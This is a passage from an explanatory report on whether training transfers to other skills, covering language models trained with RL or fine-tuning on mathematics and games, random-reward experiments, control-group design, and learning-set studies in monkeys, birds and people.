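| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

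On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Both improved on 2 tests and both declined on 4. The models moved in the same direction about as often as they would by chance, although a few of the changes were smaller than a point.

The average effect outside mathematics was also small. Scores on the four mathematics tests rose by an average of 12.1 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Gemma, compared with 3.4 and 0.9 on the other 14 tests. Those smaller gains depend almost entirely on CoQA, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference answer, so a change in style may raise the score. Without CoQA, Qwen gained an average of 0.5 points on the non-mathematics tests and Gemma lost 1.1.

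Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not, so their opposite results may come from the stage of training rather than the model family. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, so it had less to transfer. Results can also be unstable for a single base model. Huan and colleagues found that RL on these problems slightly improved Qwen's instruction-following scores and raised its score for spotting false claims by 5.0 points, but in the later experiment the same model lost 6.6 and 6.7 points on those tests, respectively.

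SFT did far more damage. Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma on all 14, and both fell to zero on the test of spotting false claims. That test asks yes-or-no questions, so random answers would get some right. The zeros therefore suggest that the models had stopped giving answers the grader could accept, and do not show that they had lost the knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues describe a similar problem after RL. They asked Qwen to look up five facts about axolotls with a software tool. The base model made one correct call to the tool and stopped. The copy trained on mathematics made the same call, but then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. The trained copy could still do the task, but failed because it had developed a habit of writing more.

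### How a preferred strategy spreads

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of training. They treat each response as two steps, picking a strategy and then carrying it out. RL makes the language model more likely to pick strategies that solve the training problems. This shift spreads to other tasks to the extent that the language model represents them similarly to the training problems, but it helps only if the favoured strategies also work on those tasks.

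The amount of spreading depends on the feature overlap between a new prompt *x′* and each training prompt *xᵢ*:

$$c(x',x_i)=\frac{\langle \phi(x'),\phi(x_i)\rangle}{\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

Here φ(*x*) is the list of numbers with which the model represents a prompt. The overlap is 1 if the two prompts have identical representations, 0 if they have nothing in common, and negative if they point in opposing directions. If π₀(*z*|*x*) is the probability of choosing strategy *z* before training and πₜ(*z*|*x*) the probability after *t* steps, then

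$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

The fraction in brackets measures how much more likely the strategy has become on a training prompt. The overlap is its exponent, so when the overlap is small, only a small part of that change transfers.

Suppose a model is trained on a single math prompt and has two strategies, working at length and replying briefly, each of which it initially uses half the time. RL raises the share of long solutions to 90 percent, so the odds of working at length go from 1:1 to 9:1. On a new task with an overlap of 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 9^0.5 = 3, so the model now works at length 75 percent of the time. Success rises from 50 to 75 percent if the new task is a planning puzzle that only long work can solve, but falls from 50 to 25 percent if it is a tool call that only a brief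 reply gets right. With an overlap of zero, neither success rate changes.

If there are only two strategies, training on the same problems can make one model better at a task and another worse only if the overlap is positive for the first and negative for the second. With more strategies, a difference in how often the models used each one before training can be enough. In the next example, two models choose among four strategies on a new task that has a positive overlap with mathematics. Each strategy either always works or never works on a given task. After long training, each model uses only the strategies that solve the mathematics problems, in the same proportions to one another as before.

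| Where the strategy works | First model's initial use | Second model's initial use |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and the new task | 30% | 20% |
| Mathematics only | 10% | 30% |
| The new task only | 10% | 40% |
| Neither | 50% | 10% |
| **Success on the new task before training** | 40% | 60% |
| **Success on the new task after training** | 75% | 40% |

The first model mostly loses useless strategies. The second loses the strategy it relied on for the new task.

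The account also explains why SFT causes more forgetting. RL strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, but SFT strengthens only the ones the teacher used. The teacher was another Qwen model, so its strategies were probably closer to those the Qwen copy already used than to Gemma's.

Some evidence suggests that strategies do shift. Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer 240 questions, each 16 times before training and 16 times after, and another language model sorted the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, half the original answers used binary search, and all 16 did after training. About 13 percent of the later answers used a method that was missing from the original 16, but most of these methods may not have been new, because a method that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent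 chance of being missing from 16 answers.

Making rare methods more common can also look like a new ability. Qwen's RL training did not include BoxNet puzzles, but it raised the share of them that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. A method that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding within 1,024. If training makes it ten times as likely, the chance is 64 percent. RL can therefore raise this score without teaching the model a new method. On AIME 2024, the same training doubled Qwen's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems Qwen solved at least once from 27 to 25 out of 30.

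Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps or list the valid strategies before testing their models, so the theory broadly fits their results but did not predict which scores would fall. This is its main weakness, and Thorndike's theory of identical elements shared it. The proof also assumes that a model's representation of prompts stays fixed during training, which is a considerable simplification.

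Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring in advance how well training will transfer. Each training step moves the model's weights in some direction. If the direction that improves performance on tables is close to the one that improves logic, a step on tables should help logic too. They tracked these directions during training and favoured domains whose directions were close to those of the others. Compared with picking domains at random, this raised average accuracy from 31.8 to 33.9 percent on a Qwen model and from 29.2 to 31.3 percent on a Llama model. The directions for mathematics and code were the least similar to those for the other domains, and were often slightly opposed to them. The measure is useful, but a two-point gain suggests that it captures only part of what determines transfer.

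### Shared method or shared topic

If strategies are what transfer, practice with the right method should help even when the subject is different. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues tested this in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), using 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics. Half the problems in each topic suited an invariant argument, which finds a quantity that stays the same while other things change. The other half suited double counting, which counts one collection in two ways and compares the results.

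This gives four sets of 500 problems. When the target is probability problems with invariants, one copy of a model is trained on worked solutions to combinatorics problems with invariants (same method), and another on worked solutions to probability problems with double counting (same topic). Each set serves once as the target, once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so a set of unusually good training problems cannot favour either kind of source.

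Goudarzi and colleagues ran this on five models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They then repeated it with 800 problems in number theory and geometry. The methods this time were the complement, which counts the unwanted cases and subtracts them from the total, and the pigeonhole principle, by which at least two of ten pigeons in nine holes must share a hole.

| | Probability and combinatorics | Number theory and geometry |
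|---|---|---|
| Average lead of same-method training | 10.8 points | 14.3 points |
| Range across the five models | 8.2 to 16.2 | 12.0 to 16.0 |
| Similarity to the target, same method | 0.705 | 0.544 |
| Similarity to the target, same topic | 0.739 | 0.727 |

In all 40 comparisons, the copy of the model trained on problems with the same method as the target did better on the target than the copy trained on problems with the same topic. This was true even though the same-topic problems were more similar to the target problems. The last two rows show the average similarity between each target problem and its closest match in the source, as judged by a program that compares the meaning of texts. When the researchers tripled the number of examples from 150 to 450, the average gain over the base model rose from 9.7 to 13.3 points with the same method but fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with the same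 topic.

Four of the five models started close to zero, so some of their gains over the base model may again come from learning the answer format. But both copies had the same chance to learn the format, so comparing them with each other is much more reliable than comparing either with the base model. The lead was also uneven, averaging about 25 points on pigeonhole problems and 4 on complement problems in the second experiment. Pigeonhole solutions may follow a more fixed procedure, or they may have been better training material, and the design cannot separate these explanations for a single method.

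Only Qwen started with reasonable scores, and same-topic training lowered them by 6.3 points in the first experiment and 11.7 in the second. This fits Cheng and colleagues' account well. Problems on the same topic probably overlap heavily with the target, so a preference for the wrong method spreads to it easily. The women who applied Latin grammar to Spanish had a similar problem. However, Goudarzi's team used SFT and did not measure overlap in Cheng's sense, so the connection is only suggestive.

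Among theories of human transfer, this is closest to Singley and Anderson's version of identical elements, in which the shared elements are procedures rather than subject matter. It also resembles the idea of a schema. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed a hint to use the fortress story, whereas the language models benefited from problems on a different topic without one. But the models had studied 450 worked examples and the students had read only one or a few stories, so the comparison does not show that models are better at noticing when earlier problems are relevant. Goudarzi and colleagues point out that sorting problems in one's mind and adjusting weights are different processes, and that similar results do not imply a similar cause.

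In each of their experiments, both topics were also branches of mathematics, and a shared method is much easier to identify between two such branches than between mathematics and law.

### What small models can show about large ones

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and researchers chose them because they are open and cheap to train. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, on separate domains.

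Experiments on small models can refute the general claim that RL on mathematics always improves other abilities. They show that a large gain in mathematics can come with losses elsewhere, and they can also reveal mechanisms, such as the importance of shared methods. But they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a frontier model. They don't reliably predict even its direction, because training on the same problems can improve other abilities in one model and worsen them in another of similar size.

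The limited evidence does not suggest that the problem goes away as models grow. The Guru team found similar patterns in models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the domains they had trained on, without a matching improvement elsewhere. But both studies used models far smaller than those at the frontier, and a larger model with broader pretraining may have more useful strategies for RL to bring out.

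The effect of longer training is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps and used them to predict the scores up to step 350, which takes nearly twice as much computation. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. A forecaster therefore has better grounds for extending a trend in mathematics scores than for assuming that the benefit of mathematics training will extend to other work.

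The Guru results suggest that developers can also avoid much of the forgetting by mixing domains, so losses in a model trained only on mathematics may never appear in a product. These experiments measured only immediate gains, so they could have missed faster learning in later training.

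## Training language models on chess and other games

Games are farther from schoolwork than most of the training in the previous section. They also offer unlimited practice, because a program can apply the rules and determine the winner. Training a model on games and testing it on mathematics is the closest AI counterpart to the human trials of chess lessons, where the benefits mostly disappeared under better controls. Several teams have reported large gains for language models, but they usually compared the trained model with the same model before game training, which is equivalent to using a passive control group.

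### Three simple games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used RL to train models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with only three cards. Each model played both sides, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. The reward depended only on who won, and the training included no mathematics. For comparison, other copies of each model imitated 25,000 winning games played by a larger Qwen model. The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics.

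| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play. The other two, which had already been trained further to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4. We would expect this pattern if games mainly elicit abilities that other training can also elicit.

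Liu and colleagues think games teach habits of reasoning that also help in mathematics. A Kuhn poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so folding is better. Working this out involves comparing cases and calculating expected values. The researchers used another language model to look for these habits in games and mathematics solutions from late in training. It found case-by-case analysis in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78 percent and 28 percent. The theory of identical elements requires shared habits of this kind, but the counts do not show that the habits caused the higher scores.

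A failed version of the training shows how easily a mathematics score can change for other reasons. Liu and colleagues normally compared each result with the average for that player's position, because moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses. When they left out this adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent.

Transfer to new games is also less impressive than it looks. In the dice game Pig, the base model won 0.2 percent of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Copies trained on any one of the three games won about 98 percent, but so did an ordinary instruction-tuned model. At noughts and crosses, the base model did worse than a player choosing random legal moves. It was probably failing to state a usable move, a problem that almost any further training could fix.

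### Chess training for a language model

A different team, Liu, He and colleagues (2025), trained Qwen3-8B on chess in *ChessArena*. The model first learned to imitate text about the rules and tactics, then the reasoning of language models that had played one another. The team then trained it with RL, using the chess program Stockfish to grade each move. The training clearly improved the model's chess, raising its rating on the team's 2025 leaderboard, which predates the current models, from 1335 to 1776.

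The team also tried RL on mathematics, with and without the chess imitation beforehand. The scores below are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2025 | Logic puzzles | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 25.9 | 25.2 |
| Chess imitation | 15.4 | 30.4 | 27.5 |
| Chess imitation, then RL on chess | 19.3 | 48.0 | 25.2 |
| Chess imitation, then RL on mathematics | 19.7 | 42.4 | 25.2 |
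| RL on mathematics only | 21.3 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the full chess training raised the score by the equivalent of about a fifth of a problem, which is too little to be evidence of transfer to mathematics. The paper's main text also reports an improvement in coding, but the LiveCodeBench score did not change. Scores on two other coding tests and a reading test fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points.

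The gain on logic puzzles is much too large to dismiss. These puzzles give clues about a row of houses, and the solver has to work out each resident's name, job and phone. Scores on medium-sized puzzles rose from 12 to 55 percent. But three quarters of the overall gain also appeared when the RL stage used mathematics instead of chess. The chess imitation stage did matter, since RL on mathematics alone added only 2 points. In that stage the model imitated careful reasoning written by other models, and no comparison copy imitated equally careful reasoning about something other than a game. After training, the model solved puzzles in numbered steps and ended by checking its answer against the clues, which would help whether it had learned to do so from chess or from another subject.

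### Learning from a program that looks ahead

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used stronger teachers, training a separate program for each of four games, including Connect Four and a small version of Othello. At each position, the program simulated 50 continuations before choosing a move. The team turned each choice into a short explanation, which often included a rejected alternative and the opponent's likely reply.

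The language model received only the position and wrote its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, which also received the explanation, assigned a probability to each possible next fragment of that answer. Training moved the original model's probabilities towards the copy's. On 15 games it had not trained on, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's win rate rose from 15 to 45 percent, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

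Molfetta and colleagues also ran a control in which the moves came from a simple fixed rule instead of a search, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The table shows the mathematics averages.

| Model | Before | Moves from a simple rule | Moves from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
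| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

For the smallest Qwen model, 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained did not depend on expert search. The remaining 2.7 points are uncertain because the team trained each version only once. The same training recipe scored 36.6 under one set of evaluation settings and 31.9 under another, a larger difference than the 2.7 points between search and the simple rule. In the unseen games, the simple rule raised the win rate to 35 percent, so search accounts for 10 of the 30 points gained there.

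This control tests whether good moves matter. It cannot show whether games matter, because both versions trained on games.

### Gains from random rewards

Researchers can train a model with random rewards to find out how much of a gain depends on the rewards being correct. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues did this with a Qwen mathematics model, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

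This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. A common form of RL compares each answer's reward *r* with the average for a group of answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answer *i* more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four answers receive 1, 1, 0 and 0, the values of *A* are +1, +1, −1 and −1. When a coin decides the rewards, a correct answer is as likely to get −1 as +1, so the average effect is zero. But the tosses seldom cancel exactly. Someone who takes 500 steps, each forwards or backwards at random, typically ends about 22 steps from the start. A model can likewise drift a long way, and may by chance move towards a better way of answering.

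Researchers disagree about why such drift would raise scores. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining and the extra training helps it recall them. In 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen mathematics model could complete more than half of the problems from that test word for word when shown the first 60 percent of each. A second explanation is elicitation, meaning that the extra training draws out a skill the model already has. Shao's team noticed that the Qwen model often solved problems by writing computer code, an approach that worked well for it, and did so more often after training.

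A third explanation is that the gains come from the training algorithm. Many versions of RL limit how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text, and Shao and colleagues suggested that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. Peter Chen and colleagues disagreed, arguing that accurate models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

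In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. They used random rewards to train a partly trained version of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights that scored 20.5 percent before this training. In some runs they replaced the training questions with random tokens (fragments of text) but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning.

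| Training questions | Runs | Average at the end | Best run | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the mathematics instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Training on meaningless questions with random rewards raised accuracy from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs, but average accuracy fell by 3 points. Accuracy changed by more than 10 points in either direction in half the runs with the instruction, and in none of the runs without it. The instruction presumably made the model answer as it would answer a mathematics problem, so the random updates changed its habits for answering those problems instead of other habits.

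Contamination may explain some of Qwen's results, but it cannot explain gains on new problems. The limit on updates is also unlikely to be the cause, because probabilities moved outside it in only about 0.24 percent of training steps. To test Chen's explanation, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so that number cannot explain the difference.

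The grading may explain some of this. The earlier version often answered a question and then made up another, and the grader sometimes scored a number from the made-up question instead of the answer. When the team ignored everything after the first answer, that version scored 41.5 percent before training instead of 2.5 percent, and training lowered its score. The best run in the table has a related problem, because its score falls from 86.5 percent to zero when the grader accepts only answers in the requested format.

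Elicitation is the best general explanation, but the grading can make the gains look larger than they are. Correct rewards still have an effect beyond that of random ones. When Mao and colleagues trained the earlier OLMo-2 version on its own answers, correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. But the change in grading adds 39 points before any training, so as much as half of the 79.5-point gain could come from the model learning to stop after its answer.

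### A control that does harm

Another control removes the lesson by mismatching the training data. Schröder (2026), in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit files with the text editor Vim. Each training record paired a request with commands that had carried it out correctly, and a larger model supplied most of the commands. In the control, Schröder paired each set of commands with the request from a different task. The model saw the same requests, commands and format, but the commands no longer carried out the request they were paired with.

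On 100 separate examination tasks, the model trained on correct pairs passed 22 of 1,200 attempts, while the untrained model and the control passed none. The control had apparently learned to ignore requests: on tasks similar to the training, it passed only 9 attempts, while the untrained model passed 133. Schröder warns that this control is "destructive, not neutral" and does not rule out some benefit from practice with the format.

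An active control in a human trial should resemble the training without doing harm. A trial of chess lessons would be worthless if the control group were taught to ignore questions. Training a language model on chess positions paired with the best moves from other positions would probably harm it in much the same way. Random rewards can also be destructive, since 15 of the 32 runs on arithmetic problems ended at 5 percent or less. Researchers need an untrained copy as well as a control copy to tell whether the trained model improved or the control got worse.

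### Which gains survive

The improvement on mathematics after search distillation is weak evidence that games teach mathematics. Molfetta's team and the SPIRAL team both tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the same six mathematics tests before any game training. Molfetta's team measured an average of 24.1 percent, and the SPIRAL team measured 32.4 percent. That 8.3-point gap is two thirds of the gain reported for search distillation. On MATH500, one of the six tests, the model scored 74.0 percent after search distillation, but the SPIRAL team measured 73.4 percent before any game training. The two teams evidently prompted or graded the model differently, so a low starting score may account for much of the improvement.

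Qwen3-8B offers a more direct test of elicitation, because users can turn its reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on raised the mathematics average by 26.6 points, from 48.3 to 74.9, without any training. Search distillation added 3.1 points with the mode off and 0.1 with it on. Some of the six tests left little room for improvement, but AIME 2025 started at 62 percent and had room to rise. For this model, game training seems to have recovered a small part of the gain from turning on reasoning mode.

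SPIRAL's results are harder to dismiss. Self-play beat imitation of games in all five models, by 0.9 to 6.8 points. SPIRAL also reports that training collapsed when models played against a random opponent, and that playing against fixed models gave smaller gains than self-play. These comparisons suggest that the type of training matters, but they do not isolate the content of the games, since a random opponent changes the difficulty, the length of play and the share of games won. The rewards also involve a lot of luck, because Kuhn poker depends heavily on the cards and a player facing an equal wins about half the time. SPIRAL lacks a comparison with the same self-play in which the winner is picked at random.

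The chess-trained model's improvement on logic puzzles is the best candidate for real transfer, because the gain is large and the puzzles, like chess, require tracking many constraints. But only 5.6 points of that gain are due to using chess instead of mathematics in the RL stage, and that figure appears to come from a single run. No game study has yet shown a gain in mathematics over an active control that contained no games.

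Gains from eliciting abilities a model already has are useful to a developer, who may not care where they came from. They are less useful for forecasting, because a model that already uses its abilities well has little left to elicit. A 10-point gain in a small base model is therefore poor evidence that training on games would improve a frontier model.

### An experiment to match an active control group

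A fair trial would start with identical copies of several models, including at least one that already reasons at length. It would give them four kinds of treatment:

- RL on games, with the real results as rewards;
- RL on tasks with no opponent and little planning, such as sorting lists or converting dates;
- RL on the same games, with a coin deciding the winner;
- no training, but the best prompt and reasoning settings the researchers can find.

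The second group is the active control, so its tasks should match the games in answer format, typical answer length, success rate and number of updates. The copies in this group should get clearly better at sorting and dates, as the controls in the n-back trials got better at visual search. If their mathematics scores fall below those of the untrained copies, the control training has harmed them and the researchers should replace it.

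They would also have to repeat each kind of training many times. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ between two groups, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. To detect the 2.7 points that separated search from the simple rule, this comes to about 9 runs per group if σ is 2 points and about 55 if it is 5. Nobody has published a good estimate of σ for game training. One SPIRAL run on the smallest Qwen model took eight processors about 25 hours, so nine runs in each of the three trained groups would take about 5,400 processor-hours. That is expensive for a university team but trivial for a leading developer.

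The mathematics problems should be newer than the models' pretraining data, and the researchers should set the grading rules before they see any results. The tests should also include distant targets, such as drafting a lease, because results on six mathematics tests are weak evidence about office work. After the first round of tests, every copy would get the same small amount of training in mathematics and lease drafting. If the game-trained copies then needed fewer examples than the active controls to reach the same standard, the games would have produced savings, which none of these studies has measured.

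## What happens as the number and variety of training tasks grows

Most of the training described so far used one task or a few, such as the dual n-back or three simple games. Some researchers have instead varied the number of training tasks and tested learners on new tasks of the same general kind. Transfer is much easier to find in these experiments, and the best-known early one used monkeys.

### Harlow's monkeys

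In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which rhesus monkeys worked through 344 small problems. In each problem, a monkey saw two objects, such as a cube and a cylinder, and got food if it moved the right one. The objects changed places from trial to trial, but the same one always hid the food. After a fixed number of trials, Harlow brought out two new objects. The monkey had to guess on the first trial, but whether or not it found food, the result showed which object was right. A monkey that fully used this information would choose correctly on the second trial of every problem.

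Medin (1972) summarises the learning curve in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*. On the first 8 problems, the monkeys got 52 percent of their second choices right and then improved slowly over the remaining trials. On the last 112 problems, they got more than 90 percent right, so nearly all the learning took place on the first trial. If a monkey uses the first result on a share *u* of problems and guesses on the rest, its score on the second choice is

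$$\frac{1+u}{2}$$

By this calculation, *u* rose from 4 percent to at least 80 percent.

The objects were new each time, so the monkeys could not have improved by learning to prefer cubes. They had also practised moving objects for food beforehand, so they were not just getting used to the equipment. The usual explanation is that they learned a "win-stay, lose-shift" rule, choosing an object again if it had food under it and otherwise switching. *Structure learning in action* separates learning how the task works, which carries over to the next problem, from learning which object hides the food, which starts again with each pair. In later experiments, monkeys also learned the opposite rule of switching after a reward, and a marble worked about as well as food as a signal of which object to choose. Both results suggest that the monkeys treated the outcome as information.

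Medin proposed a simpler explanation, in which the monkeys come to expect food from objects in general and stop attending to other things, such as which side an object is on. One result is then enough to make them prefer one of the two objects. A computer simulation of the theory produced learning curves like the monkeys', so the curves alone do not prove that the monkeys had an abstract rule.

The variety of problems mattered more than the amount of practice. In 1953 Arthur Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on only six problems, and they then did about as well on new problems as monkeys with no training. In another experiment, he used only four objects but presented every pairing of them, with each object correct in some problems and wrong in others, so the monkeys often had to work out the answer afresh. After 216 of these problems, they immediately did very well with new objects.

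Harlow's problems all had the same form, and transfer was weaker when the form changed. After solving 168 colour problems, three macaques started at chance on shape problems, although they improved faster than they had with colours. Monkeys trained on Harlow's problems also got only partial benefit when the correct object switched partway through a problem, even though the strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" works there too. Squirrel monkeys were slower to learn after 3,000 trials in which they got food half the time whatever they did. Harlow claimed only that the monkeys were "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*).

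### Same or different

Anthony Wright and colleagues measured how many examples animals need to learn a concept. Each animal saw two pictures and had to touch or peck the lower one if they matched, or a white rectangle if they didn't. Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 pairs. Once an animal had mastered these, the researchers tested it on pictures it had never seen, then doubled the training set and repeated the process. Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, count the concept as fully learned when an animal does as well with new pictures as with familiar ones. For monkeys and pigeons, that meant 80 to 85 percent correct.

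| Species | Accuracy on new pictures after training on 8 | Training pictures needed for full learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% (chance) | 128 |
| Pigeons | 50% (chance) | 256 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
| Black-billed magpies | Above chance | 128 |

Extra practice does not explain the improvement. A control group of pigeons that kept practising with the original eight pictures and took the same tests at the same points never did better than chance on new pictures. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2015) reports that the nutcrackers' accuracy on new pictures rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training pictures. Each doubling therefore added about the same amount, and going from 64 pictures to 128 helped about as much as going from 8 to 16.

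Starting with a narrow set also seems to have hurt transfer somewhat. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, birds that started with 32 or 64 pictures transferred as well as monkeys at the same set sizes. Starting with only eight pictures therefore probably explains part of the pigeons' disadvantage in the table.

Learners can sometimes transfer what they learn from only a few examples. Wright also trained pigeons to pick which of two pictures matched a third. Birds that had to peck the third picture 20 times before choosing transferred fully after training with only three pictures, while birds that pecked it once or not at all did not transfer. In a 2016 experiment by Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik, newly hatched ducklings spent 25 minutes with a single moving pair of objects, either identical or different, and then preferred to follow new pairs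 that had the same relation. The number of examples a learner needs therefore depends on how it trains and on what it has before training starts, which for a language model includes its pretraining.

As with Harlow's problems, only the content of the test was new. In a related task, pigeons learned to tell a display of 16 identical icons from a display of 16 different ones. When Michael Young and colleagues cut the number of icons to two in 1999, the birds' accuracy fell to chance. They had probably learned to judge how mixed a display looked, which works poorly with only two icons.

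### Varied practice in people

In 1978 Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had eight-year-olds practise throwing beanbags at a target. Some always threw from three feet away, and others threw from two and four feet. In a later test at three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance did better.

Raviv, Lupyan and Green's 2022 review, *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, concludes that variety usually makes learning harder at first but leads to more general skill, and that researchers in different fields have repeatedly rediscovered this and given it new names. *The role of variability*, a summary from Raviv's institute, MPI, gives the example of an infant who has seen only Chihuahuas and struggles to learn the category "dog".

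The best measurements concern the order of practice. In blocked practice, a tennis player learning three strokes finishes all the repetitions of one before starting the next, while in random practice the strokes come in mixed order. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) pooled 34 studies with 1,421 participants. The studies tested people on a variation they had not practised, more than a day after practice ended. The table gives the advantage of random over blocked practice in standard deviations.

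| Studies | Advantage of random practice |
|---|---|
| All | 0.55 |
| Laboratory tasks | 0.75 |
| Sports and other applied skills | 0.34 (not significant) |
| Under 18 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Ages 18 to 60 | 0.54 |
| Over 60 | 1.28 |

These averages are much larger than the far-transfer effects of brain training, but the tests were also much closer to the practised task. Czyż and colleagues rated the quality of only two studies as moderate and none as strong. In a 2023 review of sports studies, Achraf Ammar and colleagues found a small, non-significant advantage and called the effect a myth. Czyż and colleagues object that this review missed important databases and did not explain how it handled several results from the same people. The benefit in laboratory tasks is probably real, but there is little good evidence of a benefit for athletes or schoolchildren. These experiments are also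 weaker evidence about breadth than the beanbag study, because both groups practised the same strokes and only the order differed.

*High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* describes the psychologist William Battig's 1966 finding that people did worse during random practice, in which tasks are mixed, but remembered and transferred more afterwards. A coach who compared mixed and unmixed practice by performance in training would therefore choose the wrong one.

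Something similar can happen with artificial agents. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on growing numbers of tasks in several simulated worlds. In a simulated robot warehouse, performance on the training tasks fell as their number grew, while performance on new tasks rose almost continuously. The researchers think the models were too small to master so many complex tasks at once. The gains eventually levelled off in every world.

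### From game levels to written instructions

Machine-learning researchers began by using video games to measure the value of broader training. In 2020, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on 16 games with computer-generated levels, using between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Agents trained on few levels did well on those but badly on new ones. In some games, agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones.

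Instruction tuning applied the same idea to language. It is a form of SFT in which a model learns many tasks, each described by a written instruction, and researchers test it on tasks it has not seen. In 2022, Yizhong Wang and colleagues collected more than 1,600 such tasks. Performance on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, but using more than 64 examples of each task hardly helped. Later that year, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google used 1,836 tasks, and most of the improvement came from the first 282.

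*Scaling Laws for Transfer* looked at how the savings from pretraining depend on the size of the model and the amount of target data. When target data are scarce, the amount of data saved is roughly

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here *D*_F is the amount of fine-tuning data for the target task, *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *k* is a constant. For models trained first on English text and then on Python code, α was about 0.18 and β about 0.38. A model ten times as large got about 2.4 times as much benefit from its pretraining. Ten times as much Python data multiplied the benefit by only about 1.5, so pretraining supplied a shrinking share of what the model learned. The formula helps a forecaster estimate the value of a larger model, but it helps little in estimating the value of more varied training data, because the researchers compared only two mixtures of pretraining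 data.

### More environments for reinforcement learning

Since 2025 much of this work has concerned RL environments, which are programs that set a task, respond to the model's actions and score the result. In one of the clearest experiments, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments for *RLVE*, including ones for sorting numbers, solving Sudoku and finding integrals. Each can produce endless problems of its kind and makes them harder once the model gets 90 percent right.

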